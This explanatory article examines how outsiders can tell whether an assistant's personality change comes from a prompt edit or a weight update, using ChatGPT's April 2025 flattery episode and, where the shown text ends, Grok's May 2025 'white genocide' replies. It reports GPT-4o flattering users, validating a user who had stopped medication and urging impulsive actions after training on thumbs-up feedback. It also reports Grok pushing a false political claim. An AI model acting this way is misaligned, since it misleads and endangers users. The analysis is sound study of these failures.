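# Telling prompt changes from weight updates as causes of AI assistants' personality incidents

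## What sets an assistant's personality and what outsiders can see of it

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok is a large language model (a program that continues text) running inside a consumer product. Its personality is the set of habits it shows across conversations, such as how warm or blunt its answers are, how readily it agrees and which phrases it repeats. Companies change these habits often and mostly on purpose. Sometimes an assistant becomes flattering, hostile or odd without its maker intending it, and people without access to the company's systems argue about the cause. When ChatGPT became overly flattering in April 2025, users compared leaked copies of its hidden instructions and blamed a phrase that OpenAI later said was not the cause.

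A company can change an assistant's personality by editing its hidden instructions, which are text and can leak to outsiders. It can also retrain the model or alter the software between the model and the user, but neither change leaves anything an outsider can read line by line.

### How an answer comes about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. In short form:

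y ~ p(y | weights, system prompt, context, user message)

The symbol ~ means that the answer y is drawn from a probability distribution p, and the items to the right of the bar determine that distribution. The same question can therefore get a fawning answer on one try and a sober one on the next. A personality change is a change in how often each kind of answer appears, so a single screenshot is very weak evidence of one.

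The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets and which stay fixed while it answers. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text and then post-trains it. Post-training sets most of the model's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps of post-training. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer and other things, and how much each one counts shapes the result. Nobody writes the resulting manner down, and a trait can be a by-product of a signal that the developer chose for another reason.

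A weight update replaces the deployed weights with newly trained ones, and the product can keep the same name. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT. It rolled back one of them in April 2025, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's messages to instruct the model. It is much quicker to change than the weights. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt as a stopgap the night before that rollback began. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's outputs less than post-training changes do, though it gives no figures. The comparison is a reason to suspect the weights first when nothing else is known, but it doesn't settle any particular case.

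Prompt changes and weight updates can look alike from outside. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 and labelled the change a system prompt update. On 10 February it gave the same model a more measured tone, but did not specify whether it had changed the prompt or the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that the February change also reached the API, under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Developers use the API to call a model directly, often without the consumer product's prompt, so a change that also appears there is probably in the weights, though this is an inference.

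The context is the rest of the input, which differs from user to user. ChatGPT users can pick a personality such as Friendly, Cynical or Efficient, and OpenAI warns that saved memories, custom instructions and remarks in the conversation can override or obscure it. Memory has also become harder to inspect. ChatGPT used to save a note during a conversation, usually when the user gave a strong cue. In April 2025, the month of the flattery episode, OpenAI added a process that compiles memories from past chats in the background. Users can read a summary, but a forum post relaying the company's help page, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, notes that it may leave some memories out. Switching memory off helps, although OpenAI still uses some context for safety. Two people who type the same question on the same day may therefore give the model different inputs without knowing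 it. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of truth or of the user's interests) worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

All of this passes through the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, stores memory, runs tools and chooses settings. The harness may also choose which model answers. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that sends each message to a faster or a slower model, and OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. Settings can also change by accident, as in January 2026, when OpenAI lowered the "Extended" thinking-time setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It restored the setting on 4 February.

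Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of harness faults. For several weeks in August and September 2025, some users received degraded answers from Claude, which the company traced only to infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to misconfigured servers. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed no problem, and their reports conflicted. These faults affected quality more than personality, but they show that an assistant can change for some users and not others while its weights and prompt stay the same.

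The last step is the random draw itself, which has settings of its own. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the chance of drawing token i, whose score is z_i, at a setting T called temperature:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures make the most likely wording more frequent, along with any habit it expresses. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. Anthropic typically keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 99% or 99.9% of the probability. One of its 2025 bugs sometimes dropped the most likely token. Even with every setting fixed, the scores vary slightly between identical requests, because hardware differences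 and other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic.

| Layer | How it changes | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company trains a new version and swaps it in | About a day for a swap, after the training | A new name or a release note, often brief |
| System prompt | Staff edit a text | Minutes to hours | Published or leaked copies, for some products |
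| Conversation and memory | The user types; software stores notes | Continuously | Each user sees their own conversation and part of the memory |
| Harness and sampling settings | Engineers change code, routing or settings | With any deployment, sometimes by accident | Little, unless the company reports it |

### Attribution and the crossed comparison

Suppose a company changes an assistant's prompt and weights in the same week, and the assistant starts flattering users more. Attributing the increase to one of these changes, in the sense used here, is a counterfactual claim that flattery would have increased if the company had made only that change.

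A crossed comparison answers this by running each prompt version with each model version. Two versions of each make four combinations. The tester asks all four the same questions many times and counts the flattering answers from each. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Share of flattering answers (invented) | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 14% |
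| New weights | 30% | 42% |

Users saw flattery rise from 10% to 42% after both the prompt and the weights changed. How much of that 32-point rise is attributed to the prompt depends on the order of the changes. If the prompt changes first, it raises the rate from 10% to 14%, or 4 points, and the new weights add the other 28. If the weights change first, they raise the rate from 10% to 30%, or 20 points, and the same prompt change adds the other 12.

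The gap comes from an interaction: the two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The usual formula, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies to three features of a coding prompt, subtracts the baseline and the separate effects from the actual result. For the two changes here, that gives 42 − (10 + 4 + 20) = 8 points. Those 8 points appear only when both changes are made, so no measurement can assign them to one or the other.

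A convention can divide the interaction between the prompt and the weights. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which several mechanisms change at once. If an analyst replaces the old mechanisms one by one, each one's share depends on the order, so the result may be arbitrary. They therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each share over all possible orders. It is still used to trace root causes, for instance in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026). With two changes there are two orders, so the prompt gets (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 points and the weights get (28 + 20) / 2 = 24. The shares add up to the full 32, with the interaction split equally.

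The averaged figures are a good summary but a poor basis for decisions. The relevant figure is 4 for someone asking whether the new prompt would have caused trouble by itself, and 12 for an engineer asking how much a prompt fix would help now that the new weights are live. So when a company reports a quick improvement after a prompt edit, the prompt may still have had almost no effect on its own.

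The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the invented table, the new prompt multiplies the flattery rate by 1.4 with either set of weights, and the new weights multiply it by 3 with either prompt. There is therefore no interaction when effects are measured as ratios, but there is one when they are measured as differences. Both scales are valid, so two analysts can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the prompt and weights "combined" to cause an incident.

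Small samples would hide most of these differences. With 100 independent answers in each cell, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 14% is about 4.6 points, more than the difference itself. With 1,000 answers, it is about 1.5. The questions also have to stay the same. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which gave models workplace-style dilemmas under various assigned personas, the scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in responses and the persona for under 4%, a figure the paper describes as a lower bound. Even so, a tester who used different questions before and after an update could easily mistake a difference between questions for a difference in character.

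Experiments that test several models under the same set of input conditions suggest that weights and inputs interact often enough to worry about. *SameFact* (2026) presented the same safety facts to six models through different interfaces and measured how strongly each model's first action responded. Switching between two sets of available choices raised that measure by 13 points in Qwen and lowered it by 4 in Mistral. These models come from different companies and probably differ more than two versions of one assistant would, so the result shows that an input change can have opposite effects on models with different weights, but not how often that happens between updates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models with four scaffolds (harnesses) on four benchmarks, for 60,112 scored outcomes. The scaffold's average effect on safety was small, but it reached 47.5 points for one model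 on one benchmark. A company could therefore truthfully report that a harness change made no difference on average while users with one kind of request saw the assistant behave differently.

If the harness is also a possible cause, the full comparison covers eight combinations of old and new prompt, weights and harness, and six orders in which the three could be changed. The company has all the parts, so its main obstacle is cost.

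### What outsiders have to work with

Outsiders normally start from transcripts. Many are available after an incident, but they are an unrepresentative sample because people post the strangest answers, and the posts seldom include the memory and settings behind those answers. Outsiders then check dates. If the behaviour began the day after a release, the release may be the cause, but so may anything else the company deployed on the day of the release.

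Outsiders can also see some system prompts. Collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* gather texts that users have extracted from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other products. Some companies publish their own prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with doing so and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But a published prompt may differ from the one the product used. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the company publishes one version of its core prompt, for some chats with web search off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. In July 2025, xAI blamed an outburst by Grok partly on a prompt line that was missing from xAI's own published history, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

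With API access, a developer can experiment by sending the model any system prompt, including a leaked one, and comparing the responses. This fills in only the row of the table above for the weights the company currently serves, and only if the API model is the same as the consumer one. Model names don't reliably show which weights are in use. The company can move a name like "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" to new weights when it chooses, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to verify that even a version-pinned name keeps delivering the same model. Their statistical detector can detect a change but isn't designed to distinguish a new prompt from new weights.

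Outsiders usually can't fill in the other row, because it needs the old weights. A faulty version may be public for only a few days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, and anyone who had not run the test by then no longer could. Outsiders also don't have the full prompt the model received, including whatever the harness added.

Outsiders also lack the internal test results. Before a launch, OpenAI runs fixed question sets, has experts try the model by hand, and conducts A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version. An A/B test that varied only the weights would fill in one column of the table. The public instead gets the company's statement about the cause. The company is best placed to know the cause but also has a reputation to protect, so its statement is more credible when it includes details that others can check.

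### Why the assistant's own explanation is weak evidence

People often ask the assistant why it has changed. The reply tends to be fluent and specific, but it comes from the same weights, prompt and conversation as the behaviour in question. The model has no copy of its earlier weights to compare itself with, and the question already implies that a change took place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, lists among its concerns that models may lean towards confirming a hypothesis whether or not it matches their computations. "Did they tell you to be nicer?" is therefore a poor question, because it gives the model a hypothesis to confirm.

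Experiments on known weight changes support this. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 publicly shared models that other people had fine-tuned (trained further) from two open models, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model's handling of harmful requests had shifted from the original, then asked held-out sets of the models whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same. Direct answers were right 13% to 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The test resembles a real incident because the trainers may not have intended the shifts. However, the models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

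In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a particular topic only after a secret trigger phrase, then asked them what topic they had been trained on. Without the trigger, the answers averaged about 1.2 on a five-point accuracy scale. The average was about 4.8 after the team attached an adapter, a small add-on trained on thousands of labelled examples to describe how training had changed a model. The weights therefore contained the information, but ordinary questioning did not reveal it. Outsiders cannot fit such an adapter to a commercial assistant because they do not have access to its weights.

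A model can sometimes describe its current preferences accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller model from the same family to weigh the features of a choice in particular ways, and the models' reports of those preferences correlated with the preferences that actually drove their choices. Reports from models without that fine-tuning were almost entirely uncorrelated with those preferences, which rules out lucky guessing from general knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion weights that developed accurate self-report during training, although nobody had trained it to report on itself. To explain a personality incident, a model would also have to identify what it preferred before and which of several simultaneous changes made the difference.

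Training also directly shapes how assistants describe themselves. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) analysed successive training stages of the open OLMo models and found that the large changes in their self-reports came with fine-tuning on example answers. A weight update can therefore change an assistant's behaviour and its description of that behaviour at the same time but in different directions.

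A model can copy out its prompt because the prompt is text in its input, and many leaks happen this way. But a model that can quote an instruction can't necessarily report how that instruction affected its output. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models given prompts with planted hints used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Questioning an assistant is therefore likely to turn up prompt wording whether or not the prompt was responsible, but nothing comparable about the weights. The quoted text also needs checking. When users seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, Willison cautioned that the model might instead have found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4 by searching the web.

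## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, completing the rollout the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update improved both the model's intelligence and its personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT praised whatever they typed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) cites a Reddit post in which the model praised as genius a plan to sell excrement on a stick.

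Other exchanges were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April the company began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman said on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and paying users would get it later that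 day. OpenAI published a short explanation late that evening, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a much longer one on 2 May.

The flattery began before the 24 April rollout. In *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, published two days before the rollout, Crouse (2025) blamed an update of 27 March. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, describes complaints that built up over about ten days and then rose steeply after the new update. Altman blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, in a post that Willison quoted. One of these was the late-March version, known inside OpenAI as GG, which was also the version the company restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

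The April update, called HH internally, therefore seems to have made an existing tendency much worse. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because the previous version already flattered users to some extent. Something that predates the April incident could also have contributed to the flattery in March.

### How a phrase in the prompt became the suspect

On Monday 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, gave the first explanation from inside the company, which suggested that the prompt was the cause. McLaughlin wrote on X that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" but had since found an antidote, and that it had rolled out a first fix the night before.

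Willison then asked whether anyone had saved the prompts from before and after the fix. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user who publishes leaked prompts, had both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) presents them as a prompt diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. The older prompt contained the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The newer one replaced this with instructions to engage warmly yet honestly and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison introduced the older text as the prompt that had caused the sycophancy.

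On 29 April, the system message was a reasonable but imperfect explanation for ChatGPT's flattery. An employee had blamed it, the leaked text contained a line that might well make a model too agreeable, and the replacement forbade the behaviour users were complaining about. However, the old line was an instruction to match how users speak, which is different from praising their ideas. A model could follow it and still tell a cheerful user, in a cheerful tone, that their business plan was bad.

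News outlets repeated the explanation, usually with some hedging. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* referred readers to a system prompt change that may have caused the behaviour. But the only change in Willison's comparison was the one OpenAI had made to stop the flattery, so MacStories was presenting the fix as a possible cause. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, printed both wordings on 1 May but described the newer prompt as in use after the rollback. OpenAI had actually edited the prompt before the rollback began, so the new instructions were first used with the new weights. Goldman added that the problem probably involved more than a few words in the prompt.

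The claim also shifted slightly as people repeated it. On 29 April, Willison claimed that the old prompt caused the sycophancy. The next day he made a weaker claim about the fix. He wrote that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether removing the "vibe" line was part of it, but that without a denial he had decided to believe it was. This second claim is fairly safe, given the leaked texts.

Willison later added a correction to the comparison, writing that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The prompt edit was a temporary workaround while OpenAI rolled the model back. Neither of the company's two posts on the episode mentions the phrase. At the end of July, the Georgetown Law brief still cited McLaughlin's statement about the system message alongside OpenAI's account of its training, without explaining how the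 two were related.

Some people were more cautious with the same evidence. On 29 April, Romero asked whether the flattery came from post-training or from the prompt, and he saw no intention to flatter in the prompt's leaked wording. He suspected that OpenAI did want a more ingratiating product, but thought a combination of factors had caused behaviour this extreme. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and prompting alone won't easily remove it. Parakhin was reasoning from how such models work in general and had no special evidence about this update, but his argument was a good reason to look for causes beyond the prompt.

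### From a fix to a cause

Pliny's two prompts came from before and after the fix. To find out whether a prompt change set off the flattery, an outsider would need the prompts from before and after the rollout, say from 23 and 26 April. If the observers whom Willison mentions were right, both of those prompts contained the "vibe" line, so that line can't by itself explain why the behaviour changed.

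OpenAI edited the prompt before it had finished diagnosing the problem. The new prompt went live on Sunday night. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams responsible for ChatGPT met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong. Staff needed wording that would reduce flattery quickly, and they could choose it without knowing what caused the flattery. McLaughlin's post also dates from that Monday, so it may have reflected an early guess.

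Even if the edit greatly reduced flattery, that would not show that the old prompt had caused it, because the edit both deleted a passage about matching the user and added an instruction against flattery. The new instruction would probably reduce flattery even in a model whose prompt had never included the deleted passage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the April model flattered in 40% of its answers with the old passage, 38% with the passage deleted, and 15% with the new instruction also added. The whole edit would then cut flattery by 25 percentage points, of which the deletion would account for 2.

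An ablation, which removes one component to measure what it contributed, could separate the two effects. A tester would run the April weights with only the deletion, then with only the insertion, and count flattering answers each time. OpenAI published no such test and gave no figure for the effect of the whole edit. In its 2 May post, OpenAI said staff changed the prompt to mitigate much of the negative impact, which describes the aim and perhaps the result.

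The rollback is better evidence about the cause than the prompt edit, because it reversed a change that OpenAI had made just before complaints surged. If a behaviour gets worse when a company installs new weights and eases when it removes them, the weights are probably part of the cause. Easing the behaviour by adding an instruction against it doesn't show that the prompt was a cause, because the prompt also lacked that instruction before the behaviour got worse.

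A leaked prompt in Pliny's own collection (elder-plinius, 2025) shows almost the same "vibe" sentence in use for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 16 April, eight days before the GPT-4o rollout. *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02*, a copy posted by SokolskyNikita (2025), still has the sentence in the prompt for the related model o3 five weeks after the incident. If OpenAI had believed that the sentence alone made assistants flatter users, it would presumably have removed it from o3 by then. This is modest evidence, because both copies are unofficial and the reasoning models have different weights and may respond differently to the same words.

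None of this fully rules out the phrase as a cause, because an old instruction can start to cause trouble when the weights change. OpenAI had trained the April model partly on users' approval, and that model may have responded much more strongly than its predecessor to a request to match the user's mood. In that case, some of the flattery would have required both the phrase and the new weights.

That possibility would also reconcile OpenAI's statements. McLaughlin could be right that the company launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects, if those effects appeared only with the new weights. OpenAI's claim that the phrase was not the cause could also be true, if the company meant that the phrase had done no comparable harm before. But McLaughlin may have been referring to another part of the prompt that changed at launch, or may have been mistaken on the first day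 of the investigation.

The prompt diff can't show whether the prompt or the weights caused the flattery, because it contains no answers from the model. Finding out would require testing each prompt with each set of weights, and OpenAI withdrew the April weights within about five days of starting the rollout. Anyone who later tried the leaked prompts on the restored model would have measured the changed wording's effect on the restored weights, not the April ones.

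### OpenAI's account of the training

In its short post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its listed remedies included changes to both its training methods and its system prompts. A reader who already suspected the prompt could easily have taken this as support, but neither the plan to improve prompts nor the prompt edit of 27 April was an admission that the prompt had caused the flattery.

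According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the company tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

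A simplified model shows how changes that each look harmless could do this together. Let P be the score that the primary signal gives an answer, U a score for how much users would like it, and w the weight on U. The total reward is:

R = (1 − w) · P + w · U

Suppose a frank answer scores P = 1.0 and U = 0.4, while a flattering one scores P = 0.7 and U = 0.9. At w = 0.1, the frank answer's reward is 0.94 and the flattering answer's is 0.72, so training favours frankness. The two rewards are equal when (1 − w) · 0.3 = w · 0.5, which gives w = 0.375. Now suppose a company makes three changes that each raise w by 0.1. Any one of them alone raises w to 0.2, and the frank answer still has the higher reward, 0.88 to 0.74. All three together raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then has the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.76.

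The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real training uses more than two signals. Changes to memory or to the age of the data may also have had effects unrelated to w. But the example helps illustrate OpenAI's explanation that a reward signal can restrain a behaviour for a long time and then stop doing so after several modest adjustments, even if nobody changes the signal itself.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, gives an informed interpretation of OpenAI's post but no independent evidence about what happened. Developers usually capture human preferences by training a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, on pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, so Lambert infers that OpenAI trained an unusual reward model to predict these ratings. He suspects that this model was easy to over-optimise,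 meaning that GPT-4o could learn to score highly on it without becoming more useful. He also doubts that thumbs-up clicks are a good guide to quality, since it is unclear who regularly makes them.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change may have played a part. Its post includes no training ablation, such as a version of the model retrained without the thumbs signal. Testing every combination of even the three changes OpenAI named would take eight versions, most of which would need new post-training. Removing one change at a time would take fewer training runs and still be informative.

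OpenAI's earlier tests of the separate changes do not establish that the harm came only from their combination. The company wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A change could therefore have made the model much more flattering by itself and still have looked beneficial on the measures OpenAI used.

The internal review that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe reached a simpler conclusion. Teams examined what went into HH and found that OpenAI had given too much weight, in training, to exchanges that users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't explain how the teams established this, so it's unclear whether they ran new experiments or inferred the cause from the list of changes. In Reddit remarks that Georgetown Law quotes, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, also pointed to the handling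 of user feedback.

These accounts agree that the main cause was in training, but they all come from people at OpenAI and aren't independent of one another. The timing supports them, as does the embarrassing admission in the 2 May post that OpenAI launched the model despite its own testers' doubts. Employees who spoke to reporters anonymously months later gave a similar account. However, the Georgetown brief notes that OpenAI published only high-level summaries of its fixes and did not arrange for anyone else to verify them. The evidence is fairly strong that the new weights caused most of the April surge, but much weaker on which training change was responsible.

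OpenAI saw cases in which memory worsened sycophancy, and either the model's weights or its input could have been the cause. The update included training meant to improve how the model used memory, which would have changed the weights. Stored memories are also part of the input, so a person with a long history of chats may have met more flattery than someone with memory switched off. Lambert points out that such effects are very hard to test before launch, because evaluators would have to invent users with a realistic range of histories.

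### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Most of OpenAI's tests before the launch gave good results. The fixed question sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The company also had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made them part of the launch process. The omission was avoidable because Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, and OpenAI's own published guidelines for its models prohibited sycophancy.

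The A/B tests had a different weakness. OpenAI compared the candidate versions by how users rated them, which answers users preferred and how they used each version. HH stood out, and four employees told the Times that users who had it were more likely to come back every day. But OpenAI was judging the model by users' approval after training it partly on that approval. Flattery can raise approval in both training and testing, so the company couldn't tell from a better result whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

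Short tests may also miss how reactions change. Goldman recalls that ChatGPT called her outline ideas "amazing" and "a game-changer", and that she enjoyed it until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. A rating given after one pleasant answer would have recorded only her enjoyment. OpenAI conceded much the same when it wrote that it had focused on short-term feedback.

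Hands-on testers came closest to catching the problem. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it. The published accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the release. Both accounts can be true if the channel was not part of the formal tests, but OpenAI's wording makes it seem that its staff knew less than the employees described.

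The A/B tests could also have helped staff identify the cause afterward. If both groups had the same system prompt, staff could have counted the flattering answers in a random sample of stored answers from each group. The difference would have been an estimate of the new weights' effect with that prompt. OpenAI's post reports no such count.

It is also uncertain whether an ordinary sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. On 8 May, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). For example, a test built around factual questions might have caught a model that agreed with false statements but missed one that praised terrible business plans.

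### Two remedies at once

The rollback was not the only lasting change. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had withdrawn the new version of GPT-4o and had also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in production. Users who found ChatGPT less flattering in May were therefore comparing it with an assistant that had had different weights and a different prompt. The sequence looked roughly like this, assuming that the "vibe" line was already in the prompt before the rollout:

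| Period in 2025 | Weights | Prompt | Public evidence about flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to 24 April | March version (GG) | With the "vibe" line | Growing complaints |
| 25 April to late 27 April | April version (HH) | With the "vibe" line | A steep rise in complaints |
| Late 27 April until the rollback reached the user | April version (HH) | Emergency edit | OpenAI's statement that it made the edit to reduce the harm |
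| After the rollback | March version (GG) | Adjusted | OpenAI's description of more balanced behaviour |

ChatGPT went through all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts in about five days. A tester who had asked it the same questions many times in each period could have made a rough comparison of the four, although the adjusted prompt in the last period may not have matched the emergency edit exactly. Complaints are a poor substitute for such tests because people had less reason to post examples once Altman had acknowledged the problem and promised a fix. Complaints could therefore have fallen on Monday even if the model's answers had stayed the same.

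The third period is the most useful one for judging the prompt, because only the prompt had changed. But it lasted only from Sunday night until the rollback reached each user, at some point in the next two days. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't separate answers given during this period from earlier or later ones.

The system card's claim that prompts have less effect than post-training is plausible, but the April episode gives it little independent support. OpenAI replaced the weights after editing the prompt, but this doesn't show that the edit failed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had decided by Sunday to revert the model, before it could have seen how well the edit worked in use.

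The card's sycophancy figures compare different models. OpenAI gave each model the same set of messages, chosen to resemble real use and to be capable of provoking a bad answer, and scored the replies so that lower was better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, while gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored about 64% lower, at 0.052. The slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. OpenAI also found in early A/B tests that gpt-5-main was sycophantic less often than the most recent GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These tests measured sycophancy directly, whereas the published account of the April tests reports no direct measure of it.

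The figures don't measure how much of the April flattery came from the prompt. The comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o available that summer, months after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. GPT-5 was a new model that OpenAI had trained against sycophancy by scoring its answers and using the scores as a reward. The comparison therefore combines the effects of that training with those of every other difference between the two models. To isolate the prompt's share, OpenAI would have had to score the same model with both prompts, and the card reports no such test. The results suggest that training can substantially reduce measured sycophancy, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of April but doesn't confirm it.

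They may also overstate the improvement. Training against a sycophancy score rewards a model for avoiding the flattery that the scorer detects, which may not include subtler forms. Adler similarly told Goldman just before the rollback that trying to tell a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. A new line in a prompt could likewise remove the extravagant praise that people post as screenshots while leaving the model just as ready to agree with them.

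## Grok's two outbursts of May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the false claim of an organised extermination of white South Africans. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can call on Grok by writing @grok in a post, and it replies from a public account. The software passes the surrounding posts to the model, which can also search X and the web before it answers. Because the replies are public, outsiders saw much more of this incident than they usually see of a fault in a private chat.

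404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that a user who asked Grok for a baseball player's statistics got them, followed by a passage about attacks on white farmers. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to analyze a video of a small pig and got a discussion of South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, CNBC tried Grok and got similar replies, so users' screenshots weren't just doctored or very rare.

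xAI explained itself late on 15 May, in a statement that Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The person had got around the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on, but it named nobody and, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, did not disclose exactly what had changed.

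### Signs that pointed to the prompt

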